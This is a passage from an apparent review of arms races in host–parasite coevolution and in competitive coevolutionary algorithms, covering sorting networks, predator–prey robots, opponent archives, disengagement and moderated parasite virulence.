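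Dawkins and Krebs described biological arms races without citing Richardson, although the process is very similar to his. Smith observes that they were much more specific about who takes part, because they described races between lineages, not between individual foxes and rabbits. In software, a lineage would be the successive versions of a filter.

Biologists now distinguish escalating arms races from fluctuating selection. In an arms race between bacteria and viruses, the bacteria evolve to resist a growing range of viruses, and the viruses evolve to infect a growing range of bacteria. Under fluctuating selection, the direction of selection changes over time. *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes two forms of it. The ranges may widen and then narrow, or they may stay about the same width while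 the enemies they cover change.

In a time-shift experiment, viruses in an arms race do well against bacteria from the past and badly against bacteria from the future. Buckingham and Ashby (2022), in *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites*, a review based on 219 modelling papers, warn that fluctuating selection can look like an arms race if the experiment is too short and the observer sees only the rising part of a cycle.

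Escalation can turn into cycling when greater resistance or infectivity has drawbacks. Resistance to many viruses often slows a bacterium's growth. While this effect is small, selection favours more resistance, and then favours viruses that can overcome it. Eventually the harm from slower growth outweighs the benefit of further resistance, and less resistant, faster-growing bacteria take over. The ability to infect many types of bacteria also has drawbacks, so viruses with narrower ranges then do better. Once those viruses are common, a little resistance benefits the bacteria again.

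Restraint makes a race settle in Richardson's model, but here it leads to a cycle because the value of resistance depends on which viruses are present. In a model by Lopez Pascua and colleagues, this happens only at intermediate costs. When costs are low, the range of viruses that hosts resist and the range of hosts that viruses infect both rise to their maximum. Somewhat higher costs produce cycles, and still higher costs produce a steady intermediate range or a lasting mixture of types. At very high costs of resistance, both sides end up with the narrowest possible range, which resembles a mediocre stable state.

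A greater threat can lead to less defence, which cannot happen in Richardson's equations. Walsman, Duffy and colleagues (2023), in *Resistance Is Futile*, studied tiny crustaceans and a fungus that infects them. With extra nutrients, the epidemics were larger and the crustaceans evolved less resistance. When nearly every animal catches the fungus anyway, being resistant no longer gives an animal much advantage, but it still reduces how much food the animal gathers. This happens only if infected animals can still reproduce. A mail provider might similarly give up on a costly filter that most spam gets past, provided that its customers tolerate the spam.

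### Bacteria, algae and viruses

The best-known example of an arms race giving way to fluctuating selection is the *Pseudomonas* experiment described earlier, which Alex Hall and colleagues published in 2011. They sequenced DNA from the viruses and found signs of selection, which makes it unlikely that the later fluctuations were due to chance. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues report that the change to fluctuating selection coincided with a rise in the cost of resistance. But because the cost rose as the experiment went on, the correlation cannot show that it caused the change.

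The 2014 study came closer to a test by varying nutrients, which make resistance less of a burden on the bacteria. The researchers grew six populations of the same bacterium and virus in rich medium and six in medium with a tenth of the nutrients. Every 48 hours they moved 1% of each population to fresh medium, 12 times in all. They then took 20 bacterial and 20 viral strains from each of six time points and tested every virus against every bacterium from the same population, for 14,400 tests per population.

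Arms races occurred in five of the six nutrient-rich populations and two of the six nutrient-poor ones. In three of the nutrient-poor populations, infectivity and resistance both changed significantly over time but in no consistent direction. This fits the idea that cost produces cycling, but extra nutrients also made the populations larger, so bacteria and viruses met more often and resistance was more beneficial. The researchers modelled the two effects separately and found that either could shift the outcome. Six populations per medium is also a small sample.

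An earlier study of these populations missed the fluctuations because it tested whole populations instead of single strains. A few viruses that infect many hosts can make a whole population look versatile. An average catch rate for spam could hide the same fluctuations if a few skilled spammers kept finding new tricks while most went back to old ones.

Some arms races end because one side can no longer adapt to the other. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, a review of bacteria and their viruses, reports that in early experiments with *E. coli*, coevolution stopped after half a cycle to one and a half cycles of resistance and counter-adaptation. Each time, the bacteria evolved resistance that the virus could not overcome, usually by altering the surface molecule that the virus attached to.

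The losing side of an arms race can survive. *High parasite diversity maintained after an alga-virus coevolutionary arms race* (Lievens, Kühn and colleagues, 2024) used samples from a 90-day experiment with a single-celled alga, in which three of four populations had gone through an arms race. In the two populations examined, the race ended after about two months, when algae appeared that resisted every virus from any point in the experiment. Yet the viruses survived and remained diverse, probably by living on a minority of susceptible algae. Earlier work had shown that susceptible algae persist because resistance slows growth. *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a 2025 review, expects arms races to end with the extinction of bacteria or virus, but in many laboratory experiments both have survived.

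A greater variety of opponents can also limit an arms race. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, grew *Pseudomonas* with one or two types of virus and found that the arms race was more limited with two.

### Beetles that died out

Hosts did go extinct in an experiment by Rafaluk, Gildenhard and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid evolution of virulence leading to host extinction under host-parasite coevolution*. They kept red flour beetles with a single-celled parasite that has to kill its host to release its spores. Seven populations started with 100 spores per gram of flour, seven with 1,000, seven with 10,000 and seven with none. About every four weeks, they moved 100 pupae into 11 grams of the old flour, including any spores that had collected in it, mixed with 5 grams of new flour containing the starting dose.

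All 21 infected populations died out within five transfers, starting with those given the highest dose. To test whether the parasite had changed, the researchers exposed beetle larvae from the original stock to equal doses of the original and evolved parasites. Every strain from the low-dose populations killed more larvae than the original parasite did, while strains from the middle-dose populations gave mixed results. The four deadliest strains differed significantly from the original parasite near the end of the test, although the survival curves as a whole did not differ significantly.

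Spores had also built up to about a million per gram in the infected populations, a level at which most larvae die. The experiment had no populations in which spores could build up without the parasite evolving, so the argument that virulence was a cause of the extinctions relies partly on a simulation. In that simulation, deadlier parasites wiped out the beetles, but more spores alone did not.

A parasite that kills quickly often produces fewer spores per host, which normally limits virulence. Rafaluk and colleagues found no such trade-off, though they counted spores in only three larvae per strain. Without the trade-off, their model predicts runaway virulence. In Richardson's terms, the parasite had no restraint. Its spores can survive for long periods without a host, so even killing the last beetle would carry no immediate penalty.

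In earlier experiments with the same two species, virulence fell instead of rising. The researchers collected spores only from larvae that had died between 35 and 50 days after egg-laying and discarded any spores in the flour, so parasites that killed early passed no spores to the next generation. This selection of spores may have been enough to reverse the outcome.

### How far organisms can stand in for software

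The argument about cost also applies outside genetics. It requires a defence that takes resources to maintain, opponents who stop using an attack once it fails, and a process that drops whatever isn't currently useful. A mail provider that deletes slow, unused filter rules meets all three conditions. The beetle experiments also have a counterpart in AI training, where whoever trains two models against each other decides which versions go on to the next round. That choice can matter as much as the models' own behaviour.

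Engineered defences differ from bacterial ones mostly in memory and invention. Bacteria that have lost a resistance have to evolve it again, while an engineer can restore a deleted rule from a backup in minutes. Engineers can also copy a defence from another company or prepare for an attack that nobody has tried. These abilities should shorten or prevent cycles. Costs also change differently. The cost of a biological defence depends on the organism's chemistry and food supply, while a cheaper processor can quickly reduce the cost of running a filter. A contest between programs may therefore move from cycling back to escalation, the reverse of what Hall and colleagues saw.

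Software also spreads differently from organisms. In *Spatial Structure Mitigates Fitness Costs in Host-Parasite Coevolution*, Ashby, Gupta and Buckling (2014) simulated bacteria and viruses on a grid of 10,000 cells. When the populations mixed freely, broad resistance did not last if it greatly reduced fitness, because vulnerable types that sacrificed less fitness could spread everywhere. When bacteria met only their neighbours, broad resistance survived because viruses often wiped out clusters of vulnerable types before they could spread. A provider that sends one update to all its mailboxes is closer to the freely mixed case. If it deletes an old rule to save money, no mailbox has that rule when the old spam returns.

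The speed of change in the experiments on living organisms also cannot serve as a forecast. The two months for algae and five transfers for beetles reflect mutation rates, population sizes and the dose in the flour. For a spam filter, the speed depends on how much an old rule costs to run, how quickly spammers notice that it has been removed, and how long it takes to restore.

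## Simulated evolution: when contests produce lasting progress

Since about 1990, researchers have used simulated evolution to find out why some evolving opponents keep improving while others cycle through the same strategies. The outcome depends on the task, the choice of opponents, and the rule that decides which changes to keep.

### One generation, step by step

Nolfi and Floreano, in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, evolved 100 predators and 100 prey in a simulation of small wheeled robots. The predators had a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast, but sensed only what was within three or four centimetres. A string of bits, 256 for a predator and 176 for a prey, set how strongly each sensor drove each wheel. A generation went like this:

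1. Each predator chased ten prey, one at a time, in a square arena 47 cm wide. These were the best prey from the previous ten generations. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 time steps and 0 if it didn't. Each prey faced the ten latest champion predators and scored 1 for every escape.
2. The program ranked each population separately and kept the best 20.
3. Each of the 20 had five offspring, which made up the next population of 100.
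4. The program flipped each bit in the offspring with a probability of 2%, which changed about five bits in a typical predator.
5. The best predator and the best prey joined the lists of recent champions, and the oldest champions dropped off.

At that mutation rate, fewer than 1% of young predators were exact copies of their parent. A good strategy therefore lasted only as long as selection kept favouring it.

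Many researchers test candidates only against the current champion, which takes far fewer contests. But as Miconi and Channon point out in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, the standard then changes with every generation, perhaps too fast for lasting progress.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

The best-known early success was in designing sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. At each step, the network compares the numbers at two set positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For lists of 16 numbers, the shortest known network had 65 comparisons in 1962, and people had reduced that to 60 by 1969.

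Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, evolved 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations on a grid where networks mated with their neighbours. Hillis started every network with the 32 comparisons that most of the best known networks begin with, scored each by the share of test lists it sorted correctly, and let the better half reproduce. The best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design. The population had settled on a few designs that could improve only by first getting worse, and nearly every network passed most of the tests.

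Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at its place on the grid failed to sort. With evolving tests, the best network had 61 comparisons. When a flawed design spread widely, any parasite that exposed the flaw could spread after it. Tests that every network passed died out, so a few tests per network were enough and each generation took less computing. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with them were still changing after tens of thousands.

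Hillis reports the best network of each kind but not how many runs it took to find them, and 61 is still one worse than the human record of the time. The result is valuable because the improvement was certainly global. A network that sorts all 65,536 possible lists of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 numbers, so a researcher can test it against every possible opponent.

### Programs that grew more complex

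In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. A host program obtains resources by computing at least one of nine logic functions. A parasite can infect any host that computes at least one of the same functions as the parasite, and it takes 80% of that host's processor time. The researchers measured a function's complexity as the smallest number of basic logic operations needed to compute it, which ranged from one to five.

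Every population started with hosts that computed only the simplest function. The most complex function, which checks whether two bits are equal, requires nearly 20 instructions that interact precisely. Hosts evolved it in 17 of 50 runs with parasites and in none of 50 runs without them, though it was rewarded no more than the simplest function.

A complex function gives a host no protection against a parasite that computes the same one, so the hosts could have alternated between two simple functions forever. This didn't happen because the parasites accumulated functions. Many computed four or five, while most hosts computed only one, so a function that hosts had abandoned was still dangerous when they returned to it. The easiest escape was a function new to the parasites, which was usually a more complex one.

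Zaman and colleagues call this the parasites' "memory", and they tested its effect by removing it. In one set of runs they kept only one mutant at each step, first a host that resisted the parasite and then a parasite that overcame the host. Parasites gained nothing from being able to infect earlier hosts, and the hosts ended up no more complex than those that had evolved alone.

Memory was only part of the explanation. In another set of runs, the researchers froze the mix of parasites at the halfway point of an earlier run, so hosts faced varied but unchanging opponents. In a third set, they replayed the changing mix from an earlier run, so the parasites changed but could not respond to the new hosts. In both sets, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites were adapting to them.

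Complexity is not quite the same as ability, because a host that computes the hardest function is safe only while few parasites can compute it. With only nine functions, hosts also run out of new ways to escape. Still, the experiment shows that a contest based on matching, which tends to cycle, can keep moving in one direction when old tactics stay dangerous.

### Robots that rediscovered old tricks

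Nolfi and Floreano's prey did not face opponents like that, because they were no longer tested against a predator strategy once it had been gone for more than ten generations. Performance against champions from all generations rose for a while and then dropped suddenly, and averaged over ten runs it didn't improve.

The robots cycled through four strategies. Predators that gave chase did well against prey that sat still near a wall. The prey then evolved to move fast, and the slower predators could not catch them. Predators that waited for the prey to come close did better, until the prey evolved to sit still again. In the best run, the fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and came back at generations 58 and 98.

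The prey also evolved a temporary way out of the cycle. Some moved in small circles until they sensed a predator and then sped away, a hybrid strategy that worked against both kinds of predator. But the robots sometimes sensed the predator too late, and a pure strategy may have done slightly better against whichever predator was common at the time. Selection eventually turned the hybrid back into one of the pure strategies.

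Once the prey had a camera with a 220-degree view, both sides improved against champions from all generations, even though they still trained only against the last ten. These prey could see a predator coming and get better at escaping it, while prey with poorer vision could only switch tactics. Cycling therefore depends partly on what the players can sense and do.

### The numbers game

Robots are too complicated to show exactly where a cycle comes from. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) replaced them with players that consist only of numbers. In the intransitive version of their game, each player has two numbers, and a higher value is better for either number. Only the number on which the two players are closest decides a contest.

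| Match | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,6) against (4,5) | 3 | 1 | (1,6), because 6 is more than 5 |
| (4,5) against (2,4) | 2 | 1 | (4,5), because 5 is more than 4 |
| (2,4) against (1,6) | 1 | 2 | (2,4), because 2 is more than 1 |

A population could move from (2,4) to (4,5), then to (1,6), and then back to (2,4), beating its previous self at every step. Yet (2,4) is worse than (4,5) on both numbers.

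Noble's university lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* summarises what happened when Watson and Pollack evolved such players. They used two populations of 25 and tested each player against 15 opponents. When players had one number and the higher number won, both populations reached the maximum. When players had ten numbers and the winner was decided by the number on which the two players were closest, the values could fall, and random drift was not the cause.

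Evolution can still make progress when the rules contain a loop. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed the simplest algorithm they could think of, in which a single player produces a random mutant that replaces it if the mutant wins. They proved that this player improves steadily without limit in the two-number game.

The reason is geometric. Suppose that small mutations are equally likely in every direction. Half of all mutants then beat their parent. Of these winners, half are higher on both numbers, and the other half gain less on one number than they lose on the other. The gains outweigh the losses overall, so the average winner raises each number by about an eighth of the largest possible mutation. This result depends on mutations being unbiased. In Avida, for example, most mutations are neutral or harmful, and a strong enough bias towards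 harmful mutations could make the average winner lower than its parent.

In general, a player moves in the average direction of all the steps that would win. It wanders at random only if those steps cancel out exactly, which requires a perfectly balanced game. Funes and Pujals also describe a "deceiving" game in which the average step points towards players that lose to the starting point. Each new player beats its parent, but its chance of losing to a distant ancestor approaches certainty. Choosing the winner of a large tournament among mutants avoids this problem.

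They also tried a form of memory, accepting a mutant only if it beat each of the last several players. In a balanced game with three symmetrical sectors, similar to rock-paper-scissors, the player still wandered at random. Memory can keep a population from losing its gains, but it cannot make players improve in a game that has no direction of improvement.

### Replaying the past

Improvement is easy to see in a game of numbers, but with robots a researcher has to replay old contests to check for it. In 1995, Cliff and Miller introduced a plot of "current individual against ancestral opponents", or CIAO plot, for simulated pursuit and evasion. After a run ends, the champion of each generation plays the other side's champions from the same generation and every earlier one. Each result becomes a shaded cell in a triangular grid.

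If a population progresses steadily, its champions win more easily against earlier opponents, so the shading changes smoothly across the grid. If it cycles regularly, each champion beats recent opponents, loses to those from half a cycle ago, and beats those from a full cycle ago, which produces diagonal bands.

A master tournament adds the other half of the grid by also playing each champion against opponents from later generations. The champion never trained against these opponents, so the results give some indication of global progress. The full grid for 500 generations requires 250,000 contests. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, reduced this to 2,500 by using only every tenth champion. Their creatures, built from jointed blocks, competed for control of a cube.

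The smaller grid was also easier to read. In one run, the champions of one population had very similar records from about generation 120 onwards, which suggests that the population had settled on one type of creature and was only fine-tuning it. The exceptions were two champions, from around generations 310 and 460, which were the only ones that could beat the other population's champions from around generations 410 to 430. The earlier of the two could beat opponents that evolved about 100 generations later, but its descendants had lost that ability by then.

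Both kinds of plot cover only one evolutionary history, so Miconi and Channon also tested creatures against opponents from separate runs.

The plots are worse for identifying cycles. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published CIAO plots and found that 8 showed progress, 4 showed none, and 10 were "tartan", an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had the regular bands that were supposed to indicate cycling.

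Some researchers had taken a tartan plot as a sign of cycling anyway. To test this, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved rock-paper-scissors players that chose each move according to the opponent's previous one. Most mutations had either no effect or a large one, so strategies stayed the same for a while and then changed abruptly. The populations cycled irregularly, and the plot was tartan. Cartlidge and Bullock then switched selection off, so that every player was equally likely to reproduce whatever its score. The populations now drifted at random instead of cycling, but the plot was still tartan.

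Cartlidge and Bullock could tell the two apart only by looking at the moves. With selection on, whenever the best player in one population began to favour rock, the best player in the other soon favoured paper. With selection off, neither population's moves helped predict the other's. They compared one typical run of each kind by eye, so a statistical measure might still separate the plots. But their warning applies less to Nolfi and Floreano's account of cycling robots than to most accounts of cycling, because Nolfi and Floreano had also watched what the robots did.

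### What an archive can and cannot do

One way to keep populations from losing the ability to beat old opponents is to keep testing them against those opponents. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame", an archive of the best individual from every generation. When Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents at random from all earlier generations, the cycling largely stopped. The same types of strategy appeared, but they lasted long enough for evolution to refine them, and later champions beat most earlier opponents.

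The drawback grows with the archive. By generation 100, only about one of the ten opponents came from the last ten generations, and by generation 1,000 only one in a hundred would. The pressure to beat current opponents fades, and Miconi and Channon call the selection process "ossified" because it becomes tailored to the history of one run. They use this to explain why the robots mentioned earlier beat their own past opponents but lost to robots trained without an archive.

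In Miconi and Channon's alternative, individuals meet at random, and the program removes any individual that has lost a set number of times. Good old players stay in the population and keep testing new ones, so the program needs no separate archive. In the simplest version with two populations, though, one side soon won every contest and selection stopped.

### Four ways to choose opponents

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* is the most thorough comparison of these remedies. Nolfi and Pagliuca evolved predator and prey robots, each controlled by a small neural network, in a simulated arena three metres square. The sooner a predator touched the prey, the higher it scored, up to a maximum of 1, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's. The researchers made the prey slightly faster so that neither side would win every chase.

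All four methods used the same learning rule. The program made 40 slightly altered copies of a robot, tested each against ten opponents, and moved the robot's settings toward those of the more successful copies. The methods differed in where the opponents came from and what happened to the improved robot.

- The Archive method saved the best robot of every generation and drew opponents from the whole collection at random.
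- Maxsolve* limited the archive to 25,000 robots. To make room, it deleted robots that did no better than some other archived robot against opponents from any period of the run.
- Archive* evolved ten separate lineages on each side, which all contributed to one shared archive. This made the stored opponents more varied.
- The Generalist method had no archive. It kept 80 predators and 80 prey, and every 20 generations it copied ten robots at random and picked the ten current opponents that did best against them. It trained the copies against those ten for 20 generations and then tested them against all 80 opponents. A copy entered the population only if it outperformed one of the worst robots there.

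The researchers ran each method ten times. Each run lasted 75 billion simulation steps, or nearly 240 years of robot time at ten steps per second. The extra tests in the Generalist method counted towards this total, so it used no more simulation steps than the other methods.

All four methods produced progress in the long run. Later robots generally did better than earlier ones, including against opponents that evolved after them. But when Nolfi and Pagliuca divided the runs into ten phases, only the Generalist robots improved in every phase. With the other methods, robots sometimes got worse from one phase to the next, though less often than they got better.

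The final robots showed the same difference. The final Generalist robots did better the older their opponents were, all the way back to the first generation. For Archive and Maxsolve* robots, this held only for opponents from the last four phases. Beyond that, older opponents were not reliably easier.

The researchers then took the champion predator and champion prey from each of the 40 runs and played every predator against every prey.

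| Method | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Since 39 of any champion's 40 opponents came from other runs, these scores are a good estimate of global progress. The Generalist champions were significantly better than all the others on both sides. Archive* was significantly better than Archive, which suggests variety among the stored opponents helps. The paper also concludes that Archive* outperformed Maxsolve*, but the difference in direct tests did not reach the paper's threshold for significance. Pruning the archive made no significant difference either.

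Even the best robots had weaknesses. One Generalist predator was effective overall, but a prey that moved back and forth made it spin harmlessly in place.

### Why it helps to throw improvements away

The archive methods store old opponents, but they keep any change that helps a robot against the ten opponents drawn for that generation. If the change makes the robot worse against thousands of others in the archive, nothing reverses it until some of those others are drawn. The Generalist method checks for such losses before adding a robot to the population.

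In a hypothetical example, the weakest predator in the population averages 0.40 against all 80 prey. A newly trained copy scores 0.60 against the ten prey it trained with and 0.35 against the other 70. Its overall average is 0.38, so the method discards it, although a test against the ten alone would have shown a large improvement.

Nolfi and Floreano's hybrid prey lacked this protection. Pure strategies replaced the hybrid because they did better against the predators they faced at the time. A test against a population containing both kinds of predator would probably have favoured the hybrid. An archive makes such a test more likely, but whether it happens still depends on which opponents are drawn by chance.

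The comparison does not prove that the discarding rule alone made the difference. The Generalist method also had a larger population than the others and trained against stronger opponents. Its population is a kind of memory too, because a robot that still does well against the current opponents can stay in it for a long time. Separating these causes would require adding the same check to an archive method or removing it from the Generalist method, and Nolfi and Pagliuca did neither. They also tested only one task and chose the robots' speeds to keep the contest balanced.

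## Simulated evolution: when one side wins too much

Nolfi and Pagliuca balanced their robots' speeds because a one-sided contest can stop both populations from learning. The losers get worse, and the winners often do too. The usual way of scoring contests makes this problem, called disengagement, more likely.

### How winning stops selection

Researchers often call the two populations hosts and parasites, as Hillis did with sorting networks and their test lists. Suppose that the parasites are already winning most contests. Cartlidge describes what happens next:

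1. Most parasites win every contest. The few that some hosts can still beat score lower, so they leave few offspring.
2. Those few were the only opponents against which a better host scored more than a worse one. As they die out, the hosts' scores become more alike.
3. Eventually every parasite wins everything and every host loses everything. All members of a population now have the same score, so the program in effect picks parents at random.
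4. Mutations keep accumulating, and selection no longer removes the harmful ones. A good strategy can usually get worse in more ways than it can get better, so both populations tend to lose their earlier gains.

Disengagement can also begin on only one side. Cartlidge's example is a poker player who has learned to keep a perfectly straight face. Opponents then gain nothing from being able to read faces, so they may lose the skill. If they do, the player no longer has a reason to keep a straight face.

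### Counting ones

In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock studied disengagement in a game where they could measure ability directly. Each player was a string of 100 bits, all zeros at the start, and the string with more ones won. There were two populations of 25. Each player met five random opponents and scored one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The program used only these scores to choose parents, not the number of ones.

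Each bit had a 3% chance of mutating. In hosts, a mutated bit was equally likely to become a one or a zero, but in parasites it became a one 75% of the time. Without selection, hosts would therefore drift towards 50 ones and parasites towards 75.

In a typical run with ordinary scoring, both populations came close to 100 ones before disengaging between generations 150 and 175. They recovered, then disengaged again from generation 250 to 500 and drifted back towards 50 and 75 ones.

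The mutation rate determines how fast both populations decline. Without selection, the distance between a population's average and its resting level shrinks by 3% per generation. Hosts averaging 90 ones would fall to about 70 in 23 generations and to 52 in 100. Parasites averaging 90 ones would fall only to about 76 in 100 generations, so the gap between the populations widens even as both get worse.

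Only chance can then re-engage the two populations. Once both have reached their resting levels, a random host beats or ties a random parasite about once in 8,000 contests. If the parasites' bias is 0.9 instead of 0.75, this happens less than once in a billion contests. In Cartlidge's runs with that bias, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged.

*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) shows a similar permanent disengagement with a mutation bias of 0.75 for parasites and 0.25 for hosts. Both sides had about 50 ones when they disengaged, around generation 150. The hosts then lost half of theirs, while the parasites rose to 75 only because their mutations favoured ones. When neither side had an advantage, both reached 100.

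### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock based their remedy on biology. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, initially killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Less deadly strains later spread, because a rabbit that dies quickly has little time to pass on the virus. But Cartlidge explains that very mild strains also spread poorly, since they cause fewer of the open sores from which mosquitoes pick up the virus. Virulence therefore settled at an intermediate level.

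Ordinary scoring has no such limit, because a parasite always gains by beating one more host. Cartlidge and Bullock replaced it with this rule:

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here x is a parasite's share of wins divided by the best parasite's share in that generation, and λ is the virulence. The formula equals 1 − (1 − x/λ)², so a parasite's fitness is highest when x equals λ.

| Wins relative to the best parasite (x) | Full virulence (λ = 1) | Moderate virulence (λ = 0.75) | Low virulence (λ = 0.5) |
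|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At full virulence, parasites rank in the same order as under ordinary scoring. At moderate virulence, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one gets a score of 1, while the best one gets 0.89.

Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the earlier run with the same random numbers but switched to moderate virulence at generation 250. The second disengagement didn't happen. With moderate virulence from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both kept a high number of ones.

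The parasites benefit from losing some contests because those losses show which hosts are better. Selection can then improve the hosts, and stronger hosts expose differences among the parasites. If the parasites win every contest, the results can't be used to rank either the hosts or the parasites.

The graphs show single runs that the researchers considered typical. Cartlidge later averaged 50 runs at each of many settings and found the same pattern. Lower virulence generally meant fewer disengaged generations, and it helped most when the parasites had a large advantage.

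The rule cannot end a disengagement that has already begun. If every parasite wins every contest, they all have x = 1 and still receive the same fitness. Cartlidge started some runs with the populations already disengaged and found that virulence made no difference to how long they took to re-engage.

Virulence affects what happens next if one parasite loses one of its five contests while the others win all of theirs. Full virulence makes that parasite the least likely to reproduce, so the populations may immediately separate again, whereas moderate virulence makes it the most likely to reproduce, which brings the populations closer together.

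### The cost of going easy

Reducing virulence also weakens the pressure to improve. Cartlidge measured this effect by making players compete within a single population, which prevents one population from outpacing another. After 600 generations, players had an average of 99.1 ones at full virulence, 94.8 at moderate virulence and 75.1 at the lowest setting, λ = 0.5. At that setting, selection favoured players that won half as often as the best player, so it held back the players with the most ones.

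A long disengagement can do more harm. Hosts tested against random strings that didn't evolve stayed at around 60 ones, about 30 fewer than engaged hosts had but 10 more than disengaged hosts drifted to. A poor test that sometimes distinguishes between candidates is better than an opponent that beats them all.

The best virulence is therefore the highest at which the populations don't disengage, and it changes as they evolve. Cartlidge tried adjusting virulence automatically. A player that faces five opponents, with ties allowed, can get 11 different scores. The program counted how many of these occurred in a generation and lowered the virulence when few did. One version nearly eliminated disengagement and still averaged 99.2 ones in the single-population test.

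But keeping populations engaged doesn't necessarily make them better. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared two automatic methods, with 50 runs for each combination of mutation biases. One adjusted λ to keep a population's average score near 0.56. The other, called substitution of the fittest, acted when the gap between the two populations' average scores grew. It replaced some of the leading side's best players with that side's worst, and some of the trailing side's worst players with that side's best.

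Substitution kept the populations engaged in all 50 runs for 38 combinations of biases, compared with 12 for the older method. Yet hosts reached the maximum of 100 ones about equally often with both methods. In some of the runs where the older method failed, the populations disengaged only after the hosts had reached that maximum.

### Even contests that go nowhere

Two populations can also share their wins equally and still learn nothing. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess programs that take turns playing white. If every program deliberately loses when it plays black, each wins half its games. A program that tries to play well as black may gain little at first, because its opponents already let it win as white. The populations are in a mediocre stable state, even though the gap between their average scores would be zero, as in a healthy contest.

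Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, call such arrangements collusion, although the players need no intention or agreement. The players may draw every game, take turns giving each other easy wins, or keep playing the same narrow kind of game. Narrow play can sustain itself. If most games lead to one type of position, skill in that type helps players win, and players with that skill do better by steering games towards it. They may never learn to play other positions, so an outsider could easily beat them there.

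Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack, who wrote about mediocre stable states in 1998, proposed adding a third population. A parasite earns points for beating hostile hosts and for losing to friendly ones, so it gains little by beating both groups or losing to both. Cartlidge objects that this is complicated and that it assumes a parasite can be hard for one group and easy for another.

Collusion may be inherently harder in some games. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained a neural network by playing it against slightly altered copies of itself and adopting a copy if it won more than half of a few games. The network improved rapidly, then "sank into mediocrity". They attributed the decline to luck, since a worse copy can easily win a few games of backgammon.

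They then made each pair play every set of dice rolls twice, once from each side. If a copy won at least three games out of four, the network moved only 5% of the way towards it. After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program.

Blair and Pollack conjecture that much of this success comes from backgammon itself. Draws are impossible, and the dice force players into varied positions. Until the two sides' pieces have passed each other, either player usually has at least a 15% chance of winning, so one player can't easily hand the other a certain win. Their experiments don't show how the same learner would do without dice.

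They also argued that the learning method mattered less than the game and the coevolving opponent. Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* that their network was substantially weaker than Tesauro's 1992 networks, which were trained with a more sophisticated method. A suitable game can help a simple learner improve, but the learning method still affects how far the learner gets.

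Pollack and Blair have better evidence for the value of an evenly matched opponent. They trained networks against fixed opponents that were weak, middling or strong. The networks learned quickly when their chance of winning was near 50%, and slowly when it was much higher or lower. Networks that faced the current champion, which improved along with them, beat all three groups. These results are averages over only four runs per opponent.

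Coevolving tests can also push learners out of a mediocre state. In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell evolved rules for deciding whether a string of 149 bits contained more ones or zeros. Each rule updated every bit using only that bit and its three neighbours on each side. Many rules used a crude shortcut, such as answering "zeros" unless the string contained a long block of ones.

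Only 2 of 100 runs with random test strings found a more sophisticated type of strategy, compared with 86 runs with evolving strings. Strings with misleading blocks spread because they fooled rules that relied on the shortcut, which favoured rules that didn't. A string scored nothing if a rule classified it correctly, and scored more for fooling a rule when the majority was large. This discouraged impossibly difficult strings, but the experiment only compared evolving tests with random ones, so it doesn't show how much the scoring contributed. Some of the better rules also became less general because the tests exploited their particular weaknesses.

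### Why variety is not enough

A varied population can still disengage if all its members lose to every opponent. Random drift may even increase variety without making the contest closer. Cartlidge and Bullock therefore compared moderated virulence with resource sharing, a common way to preserve variety. Under resource sharing, the players that beat a given opponent split one point, so a player scores more for beating an opponent that few others can beat.

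The comparison used a matching game with two populations of 50 strings, hosts and parasites, with each string 100 bits long. In effect, each parasite tosses a coin that is more likely to land heads the more ones the parasite has. With 60 ones, it lands heads about 95% of the time. On heads, the host must match at least 30 of the parasite's ones, and on tails, at least 30 of its zeros. Parasites are hardest to beat when they have about as many ones as zeros.

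| Parasite virulence | Resource sharing | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No | Hosts switch between specialising in heads and in tails, and sometimes lose every contest |
| Full | Yes | Hosts split into a heads group and a tails group and stay that way |
| Low (λ = 0.5) | No | Hosts become generalists that can win on either toss |
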